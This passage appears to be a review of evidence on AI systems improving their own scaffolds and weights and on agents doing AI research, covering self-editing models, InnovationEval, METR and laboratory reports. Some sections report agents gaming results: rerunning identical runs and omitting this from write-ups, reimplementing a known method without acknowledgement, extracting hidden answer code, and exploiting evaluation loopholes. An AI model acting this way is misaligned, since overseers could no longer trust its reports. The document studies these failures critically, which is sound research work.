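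Hebbar and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: matching Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges, speeding up a GPU program used in predicting protein structures, and filling in missing readings in gene activity data. On each task, the Feedback-Agent rewrote the scaffold until the scores stalled and then switched to training.

| Task (higher is better) | First scaffold | Best scaffold | Best scaffold plus training | Previous record |
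|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| GPU program, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Gene activity, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The scaffold accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on the legal task and four-fifths on the gene data, but almost none on the GPU program, where training cut the running time by 92%, from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. However, *SIA-W*, a conference abstract covering the same three kinds of task, reports a cut of only 19%. Its figures for the other two tasks are close to those in the longer paper, so the GPU result calls for the most caution.

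The legal result has a different problem. The 70.1% score may overstate how well the model's scripts would classify new cases. The paper describes scoring the scripts written during training by running them on the test cases, so training optimised the same score that the paper reports. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge a related risk. The scaffold and weight updates both optimise against the same verifier, so the final combination can score well on it and still break easily when something changes.

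They conclude that training gives a model knowledge that no scaffold edit can supply, but their gene-data result suggests otherwise. The improvement there came from two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative values, and anyone could add those lines to a scaffold. Training was useful because it produced a fix that the scaffold search had missed, but this doesn't show that the search had reached the limit of what the original weights could do.

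The updated gpt-oss-120b makes the next attempt at the task, so the new weights carry over in that sense. But Sonnet makes every decision about what to improve, and the system never changes Sonnet. The paper leaves training the model that makes these decisions to future work.

### Better scaffolds as a source of training data

SIA trains a model for one task at a time. Scaffolds could also affect later general-purpose models, because developers can train those models on records of agents at work. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a better scaffold gets better work out of a fixed model, and that training on records of this work improves the next model. They study what they call "the first half" of this loop, which ends when the records are produced.

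The scaffold in this system is a written plan for a team of agents. It sets out each agent's role and instructions, what the agents tell one another, and the order in which they work. After each attempt at a task, a language model compares the result with that of the previous attempt. Another model call then uses the history of these comparisons to revise the plan. Each round needs only one new attempt and one comparison, so the method uses far less compute than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which searches through an archive of agents.

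Lee and colleagues tested the method on 30 invented machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Each task required a complete code repository, and two language models judged the results. After a few revisions, Claude models at a high reasoning setting won more comparisons than the same models at even higher settings. Opus 4.8 also cost up to 60% less to run this way than at the ultracode setting.

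This is one of the few pieces of evidence on step 2 in which a system revised its own scaffold, but it's weak. The system revises its plan while working on a task, so we don't learn whether the revised plan would help with the next task. The scores also reflect only which repositories language models prefer, and a preferred repository may not come with records that make better training data. The weights stay fixed, so there is no updated model to run another round.

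Lee and colleagues also cite a finding by Wang and others that evolved scaffolds don't consistently beat simple methods, such as generating several answers in parallel, once the search counts toward the budget. A similar doubt applies to SIA, because Hebbar and colleagues don't compare the trained model with an untrained one that gets the same number of attempts.

### Four rounds on a 30-billion-weight model

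*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes a much larger training effort at Amazon. Over several weeks, agents post-trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters for a public NVIDIA competition that tests whether a model can work out the hidden rules behind logic puzzles. People supplied the base model, a data pipeline, and training and test code they had checked.

Each round begins with eight identical agents, each with its own copy of this starting kit. One reruns the baseline to measure how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each explore a different kind of change, such as adjusting the mix of training data or the training schedule. They edit the code, launch training jobs, fix failures and write up the results. Another agent summarises the eight reports, and a final agent rewrites the research policy for the next round.

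| Round | Internal test score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting kit | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The agents' model scored 0.86 and ranked 8th of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, while the best human entry scored 0.87. The agents covered six-sevenths of the distance between the starting recipe and the top entry. This task is harder than training a tiny model, because each trial is slow and expensive and an agent can't repeat it to average out the noise. However, the result comes from one campaign on one benchmark, and the system consulted the public leaderboard between rounds, so 0.86 isn't a score on an untouched test. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights. They had no human results for comparison, so they present the runs only as evidence that the loop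 works at those sizes.

In round 3, the agents found ways to do much better on equation puzzles, which raised the internal score sharply but barely moved the competition score. Under the policy for round 4, the agents were to look for changes that raised the competition score even if the internal score fell, and this worked. Shi and colleagues describe the reversal as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That's a little generous, since under the system's fixed rules the competition leaderboard already took precedence and a gap between the two scores already counted as a warning. But the agents did work out where the internal score had stopped being useful, which is a real part of research. The single agents that Lim and colleagues studied almost never reconsidered their approach, whereas here people had built reconsideration into the procedure.

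Every agent starts from the original kit, even after a successful round, so no round builds on an earlier round's model. Only the written policy carries over, including its current recipe and a list of dead ends. Shi and colleagues chose this after an earlier design failed, in which specialised agents handed half-finished work to one another and unnoticed variations accumulated until nobody could tell which change had helped. Fresh starts keep the results comparable. The design also doesn't have a trained Nemotron model take over the agents' work.

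### A large model edits a small one

Training changes a model's weights through a huge number of small automatic adjustments. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three co-authors at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, about having a language model select which weights to change instead. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model that tended to repeat itself on maths problems until it reached its length limit.

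The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the procedure in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. In an initial test, 85 of 96 answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the small model on practice problems in up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a signal that two layers were writing, and weakened that signal by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the successful session lasted about 20.3 hours.

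| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Most of this gain must come from answers that now finish. The researchers checked this by repeating the experiment with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. The Czech site Root.cz, in *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, also attributes the Qwen gain mainly to removing a fault. It adds that the researchers published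 complete logs, so others can check the work.

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved, told the Hindustan Times that Astra probably has this ability only because it learned from earlier experiments where people did the same thing. The newspaper also notes that the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra. An edited Qwen still fails half of MATH-500, so it could not replace Astra as the editor.

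### A model edits itself

Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in which a model edited its own weights. The group, led from the University of Illinois, gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its weights and its marked answers to practice maths problems. In each session, the model could run code up to 200 times and test itself up to 20 times, with or without its edit. The software blocked every form of training, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

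One tool let it weaken a chosen signal:

W′ = W − αuuᵀW

W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, u is a direction in the output space (a vector of length 1), and α is the share of the output along u that the edit removes. With α = 0.05, the edit reduces the layer's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged.

Like the smaller Qwen, this model often failed to finish its answers. For its direction u, it used the difference between its internal states on finished answers and on answers that reached the length limit. Removing this direction from late layers made its answers worse. Removing 5% of it from layer 8 raised accuracy slightly, from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 held-out problems. In a previous session, the model had withdrawn its edit after testing it.

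The researchers then added a check. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested the edit on practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use. In five of the eight sessions run this way, the model withdrew its edit. In the other three, accuracy rose by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the 0.5-point gain was not statistically significant. The best edit raised accuracy to 63.8% by increasing one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type.

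Fan and colleagues write that over these eight sessions the model's accuracy "only rises". Accuracy did rise with each submitted edit, but the gains don't build on one another, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the last. Three unrelated results would also come out in rising order one time in six by chance. The original model did all the editing, and Fan and colleagues list having the edited model run the next session among their suggestions for future work.

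The researchers also asked the model to repair a copy of itself in which they had overwritten part of one matrix with noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 problems. The intact model found the damaged matrix and capped its most extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought the copy to 55.0%. The repair also raised accuracy across six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on text.

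Fan and colleagues argue that this ability emerges with scale, because the 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 made no edits and the 4- and 9-billion versions broke themselves by adding random noise. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since no model improved itself when all had the same limit on answer length. The 27-billion version withdrew its edit under that limit, and its successful sessions used a shorter one, which left time for more tests. The repair task shows a clearer difference because only the largest model completed it, but the paper reports only one session per size.

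*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom, reports that two earlier sessions with the added check submitted nothing, and that the newsroom had found no independent replication by 26 November. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every new version that a model makes of itself.

### Programs inside a network

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a company blog post, describes an agent that intervenes while a network is still training. The agent reads the network's internal state, looks for what it is failing to learn, and can change the data, the training objective or the network's structure. Its most unusual changes are "code layers", small programs that it writes and inserts into the network.

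In one of the company's experiments, a network learned classical algorithms at certain problem sizes but failed at the sizes in between. Adding code layers raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the network being repaired, and its score on two 2026 maths contests, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. These are the company's own figures, which it describes as early results. The contests are small, so the seven-point gain amounts to a handful of extra correct answers.

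Code layers also make θ and Σ harder to tell apart. An agent that writes an exact program for a task and places it inside the network has done something similar to writing a tool, even though the result counts as a new model. And a higher contest score wouldn't show that the altered DeepSeek had become better at redesigning networks.

### Fitting, repairing and general improvement

A model can score higher after a change to its weights for quite different reasons.

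SIA and A-Evolve-Training each fit a model to one task. gpt-oss-120b got better at writing scripts for Chinese criminal cases and Nemotron got better at one competition's puzzles, but we don't know what happened to their other abilities. This kind of fitting is valuable and common in industry, but repeating it for a hundred tasks could produce a hundred specialized models without producing a successor.

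Weight editing mostly repaired defects. Repairs can have broad effects, which makes them easier to mistake for general improvement. Astra practised on maths, but the small Qwen's score for following instructions tripled. Fan and colleagues' damaged copy improved on text and on all six image benchmarks but was still worse than the model it came from. Gains across many benchmarks therefore aren't enough to show that a model has new abilities, because it may only have recovered ones it already had.

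A fairer comparison would fix the original Qwen's defect by other means, such as a decoding rule that discourages repetition or a higher output limit, and then measure how much of the edited model's lead remained. If most of the lead disappeared, the edit would be a convenient repair with a lasting benefit. If the lead survived and extended to tasks where the original model rarely reached its output limit, that would be a first sign of general improvement. The near-zero result with Gemma suggests that the lead would shrink considerably.

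### Steps 3 and 5

These experiments strengthen the case for step 3. Agents have run post-training on models with 30 billion or more weights, chosen between training algorithms and recovered from failed jobs. People supplied the task, the test and working training code. Weight editing adds less to that case because it involves no training. It gives AI systems another way to change a model, but so far it has only fixed narrow faults.

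There is almost no evidence on step 5. In SIA, the trained model continues the task while another model decides what to improve. In A-Evolve-Training and the Illinois experiment, each round starts again from the original weights. The Illinois model did produce an edited version that beat its editor on held-out maths problems, and the small models in PostTrainBench never came close to that. But nobody has tested whether the edited version is a better editor.

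That test would take little compute by the standards of this field, because the sessions that produced the largest gains took only a few hours on one GPU. Researchers could have the original and the edited Qwen3.5-27B each edit a fresh copy of the same weights, with the same tools and limits, and compare the gains. They would need to run many sessions with each model. The original withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions and gained between 0.5 and 6.6 points in the other three, so a difference between two single sessions would mean very little.

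## Independent tests of whether agents can do AI research

An agent that repeats a training recipe with the same data and computing power will end up with roughly the same model. To get a better one, it needs more data, more computing power or a better recipe. It also has to recognise when a recipe is better, which is hard because a new method can look good if the run was lucky, if it used more computing power than the old one, or if it happens to suit the test. A laboratory that gets this wrong may waste a very expensive training run.

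AI research involves much more than running code. Epoch AI's first list of the tasks in a frontier company's research has more than sixty entries in six categories. Many tests of agents cover a narrow part of this work, in which the agent can track its progress by a score. Examples include post-training benchmarks and a speedrun from Prime Intellect, where agents had to train a small GPT model to a fixed accuracy in fewer steps than a baseline of 3,290. The agents in the speedrun also knew that a better method existed, which researchers at the frontier often don't know.

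Even with a score to aim for, agents rarely come up with new methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analysed 252 solutions that agents produced for AI development tasks. Only 3 (1.2%) used a novel approach, under a strict definition that required the core idea to clearly go beyond established ones. The agents mostly combined established techniques, and 16 solutions (6.3%) exploited a loophole in the evaluation. Step 4 doesn't require new methods, but an agent without them has to choose and combine known ones as well as the best human teams do.

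### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) concludes "not yet". It reports early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers recently found.

The agent has to develop a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing baseline. It has 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and it does everything itself, from thinking of ideas to analysing the results. Its technique is compared with a human-developed one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Their results are given as percentages of SDPO's gain over the baseline, so 100% matches SDPO's gain.

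On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35%, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the techniques at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Sol seems to have copied even that part from earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

Both models claimed more than this. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better results. If chance alone made the final score vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs would beat the average run by about 1.5 points, even though nothing had improved. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen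 and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way a person has to check every result.

The researchers also tested two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the answer, the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

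These later runs matter more for step 4 than the failure to invent SDPO, because the agents fell short of a known method even when they had a description of it.

InnovationEval has used only one technique so far, SDPO, and Owen and Bye plan to expand the evaluation. SDPO is also a demanding standard because it succeeded in a field where most ideas fail. A typical human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either, but the difficulty of finding such an idea doesn't explain why the agents that had seen the paper fell short.

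### Research questions without a score

InnovationEval still gave agents a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no such number. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. An agent worked on each question and wrote its own paper. Researchers from the original study, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper.

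One question was how to control the personality a chatbot adopts. The other was how to build a detector for shifts in tabular data that a model can't handle. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for model calls, more money for GPUs, and full internet access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent worked out that four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. People fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they didn't help with the research.

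The grades were still low:

| Criterion | Chatbot personality | Shift detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

Both papers had worse problems than a lack of originality. In the personality study, the agent picked the traits by hand, used a small training set without justifying it, and relied on a measure that the reviewer thought might be circular. In the other study, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

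Both agents also settled on an approach far too early. The first had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after 5. The second ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and tried no others in the more than 100 hours it had left. It then put its paper through ten rounds of AI review, each ending in a weak rejection. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half their model-call budget unspent. Lim and colleagues found agents similarly reluctant to change strategy in post-training.

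Unlike the models in InnovationEval, these agents didn't inflate their results. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This difference may have arisen because InnovationEval gave its agents a number to increase, though the two tests also used different models.

Two questions are a very small sample, and a few failed attempts don't prove that something is impossible, whoever grades them. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that imminent, runaway self-improvement is unlikely. But the most serious faults in the papers don't depend much on taste.

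### Nearly a thousand agents on alphaXiv

Agents got much better marks in a twelve-week experiment on alphaXiv, a platform for sharing and discussing preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). According to iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies there between 19 August and 12 November 2026. They criticised one another's plans, repeated calculations after objections and withdrew claims that proved wrong. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers, and the reviewers also reran experiments.

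Two AI judges then scored 202 of the studies and comparable human preprints in a blind comparison. The average scores out of 10 were as follows:

| Criterion | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The scores for rigour are plausible, since agents can easily run extra checks and the reviewers in this community could rerun each other's code. The scores for matching claims to evidence are harder to interpret, because a study can score highly by claiming very little. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made their papers more honest by claiming less, which also made the papers less interesting.

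AI judges also assess some of these criteria better than others. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which agents reliably caught technical problems in student projects but missed problems of interpretation and context. It also reports that automated novelty checks were often correct but for poor reasons, and that they missed earlier research that was spread over several papers or absent from the databases they used. The human lead of 0.3 to 0.4 points on novelty and significance is therefore weak evidence of the size of the real difference.

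People also did some of the work that the agents were bad at. They set the general research directions and budgets, and afterwards had to sort through the studies to find the results worth attention. Recognising which results matter is a large part of improving a training recipe. Within the directions they were given, the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests.

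### METR on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the research organisation METR reached a similar conclusion by testing GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks rather than running a research project. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

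| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research by relying instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. METR also concluded that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

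This is an informed inference rather than a test result, and it assumes that the other leading models couldn't automate research either. Sol later did poorly in InnovationEval and in a follow-up run by Kirgis and colleagues, which supports the inference. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

### What a better scaffold could change

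A scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers raised Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings that control how much of its earlier reasoning and actions an agent keeps. A low score on a research test could also result from the scaffold's settings.

To test this possibility, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector study with Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Sol improved by using real shifted data, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and again ran experiments too small to be conclusive. The failures are therefore not unique to OpenClaw. But this run changed both the model and the scaffold, and the researchers spent less time refining the Codex version. In the original runs, a fault had also forced OpenClaw to restart the agent's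 session 14 times in one study and 5 times in the other, and the agent lost some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt this mattered, because both papers were poor.

Some of the failures look easy to fix, since a scaffold could enforce a page limit, repeat instructions that the agent tends to forget, and keep it working until the budget runs out. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, says that some experts expect a tighter scaffold to solve part of the problem. The agents' tendency to stick with failed approaches would be harder to fix. They could already create helpers that had no information about those approaches, but they rarely used them to start again. A scaffold could force a fresh start, as A-Evolve-Training does between rounds, but the agent would still need a better idea.

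In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye compare models rather than scaffolds. A scaffold that logged every rerun and retested the final method would make the agents' reports more trustworthy, but it would mostly remove false gains. A library of papers made a large difference in TrainExplorer, but it might not be enough either, since Fable 5 fell short even when it had the right paper.

The other two tests provide less evidence about scaffolds. On alphaXiv, the agents reviewed one another, which worked as a kind of shared scaffold and may explain some of their rigour, but the average scores don't separate the effect of these reviews from that of the models. METR ran Sol in a standard loop that alternates reasoning with tool use. It thinks a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A different scaffold might therefore have changed METR's estimates, but is less likely to have changed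 its judgement, which rested mainly on other evidence.

Kirgis and colleagues made one small attempt at step 2, which concerns scaffolds that AI has improved. After their pilot runs, they gave Fable 5 the full logs and asked it to edit the research scaffold to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run and swapped rules in and out, but didn't fix the main problems.

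In coding, by contrast, models often improve scaffolds, probably in part because a coding benchmark provides dozens of quick, clear results, whereas a research project takes days and produces one expert verdict. However, the research test was a single attempt, and Fable 5 was editing a scaffold for another model. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Those limits may have lowered its InnovationEval result as well.

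There is some reason to think that better scaffolds help with the engineering side of research, but almost no evidence that an agent can improve its research judgement by changing its own scaffold.

### Newer models and step 4

Repeating a test on new models is harder for research than for coding. Once a paper is public, later models may learn its contents, as Astra seems to have done with SDPO, so each round needs a new unpublished result. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. METR has since studied how much newer models help people. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This supports the view that better AI speeds up laboratories that people still direct, but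 the pilot didn't measure research done without people.

Agents are improving quickly on tasks with a clear score. Vals AI gives agents 24 hours on one GPU to develop a program that compresses a dataset, then compares the size of the compressed data with an established program's output. Running in Claude Code, Fable 5.1 produced output about 9% larger than the established program's, and Fable 5.2's was 0.6% larger. OpenAI also reports rising success rates on its own research tasks.

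Agents seem to be improving more slowly at work without a clear score, though the evidence is less direct. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

No agent in these tests met the condition in step 4, and none of the tests took place at frontier scale. How much this matters depends partly on how frontier models improve. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that improvement comes from open-ended research and how much from raising well-defined scores. If most of it comes from raising scores, agents with poor research judgement could still make a lot of progress by running huge numbers of experiments. But the agents in InnovationEval had a well-defined score and thousands of GPU-hours, and still fell well short of the human method.

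## What laboratories report about AI's part in building their next models

Independent tests mostly give an agent a whole research project, and so far the agents have done badly. AI companies instead report on the many smaller jobs that agents do within projects run by people, and their figures are much higher. These figures are also harder to check, because the companies, which sell the agents, choose what to measure and keep most of the data private.

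### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training

The clearest case of a scaffold helping to train a later model dates from 2025. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is a scaffold in which existing language models keep rewriting a program to raise its score on an automatic test. A person has to set it up first. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions for the task, an example program to start from, and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. The system then repeats a loop that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection:

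1. The system picks some of the better programs from its collection.
2. A language model changes them to produce new candidates.
3. The evaluator runs the candidates and scores them.
4. The best of the working candidates join the collection.

AlphaEvolve also tries to keep programs of different lengths and complexity, so that the search doesn't narrow to variations on one idea. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive has a similar purpose, but that machine edits its own scaffold, whereas AlphaEvolve edits whatever program a person has given it.

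Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel used in training Gemini, its family of language models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on an AI chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. This kernel splits the matrices into tiles, and its speed depends on how well the tile sizes suit the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the sizes. In the 2025 paper that introduced the system, Google DeepMind reported that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

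The second number is so much smaller because the kernel is only one part of training. If a kernel takes up a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the share of the total time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s)

Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast shortened training by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time. Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%.

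Running time is easy to measure, so there is little reason to doubt the result, and one per cent of a frontier training run is worth a lot of money. But a faster kernel only does the same calculation sooner. This makes the next model a little cheaper to train, or lets it train a little longer for the same money, but doesn't otherwise make it more capable. People also chose the kernel and decided to use the new rule. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that scaffolds can speed up laboratories that people direct. It is weaker evidence for step 5, which would require the new Gemini model to find better speed-ups than the old one when both start from the same code.

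### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025.

The figure is the share of lines of code merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote. Its leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

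The share of lines written by AI measures only who typed the code. If an engineer decides what a program should do, has Claude write it and then reviews it, Claude has written nearly all the lines but done much less of the thinking. The amount of code can also mislead. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

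Kwa (2026), at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase implies for research. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about code quality and concision. If Claude writes longer programs than an engineer would, or more programs that nobody needs, the true gain is smaller.

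Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much they got done with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer in March was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The best of these measures may be how often Claude finishes a job without an engineer correcting it. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

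However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. An AI judge may miss errors that a person would discover only weeks later. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month, as Anthropic acknowledges.

### Faster training code and better next steps

One Anthropic test is close to machine-learning research. The company gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

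Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. AlphaEvolve, for example, gained only 23% on a kernel whose tile sizes Google DeepMind's experts had already tuned. The comparison between models is more informative, and it leaves little doubt that Claude has become much better at this kind of task, where someone else sets the goal and every attempt gets a quick, clear score.

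Anthropic has also let Claude run a research project from start to finish, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude-powered agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined agent time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

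This is far better than agents did in InnovationEval, where they also had a score to aim for. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matters more for step 4 than the 97% does.

Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, then picked the better of Claude's and the researcher's choices. It picked Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

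Anthropic selected moments when the researcher went wrong, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, where their suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a project had equal numbers of both kinds, Claude's win rates of 64% and 20% would average about 42%. We don't know the real mix, but an agent in charge of a project can't pick out the moments when a person would have gone wrong. The rise between the two models is better evidence, because both were tested on the same 129 moments.

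### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Here, Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises (Infobae, 2026). None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy.

Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude models helped rate how much of the work Claude could lead. The figure could still be accurate. The definition also doesn't specify which tasks make up the 26%. If these are routine tasks, leading them wouldn't bring Claude much closer to choosing what a new model should learn or how to train it.

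A laboratory could reach a much higher figure and still not satisfy the successor claim. Even if Claude led every task from a high-level instruction, people would still write the instructions. They could direct an entire training project this way while doing little of the work themselves.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

If AI does so much of the work, the models should be improving faster. Anthropic's own assessments had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR then studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff for about eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. It concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

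| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
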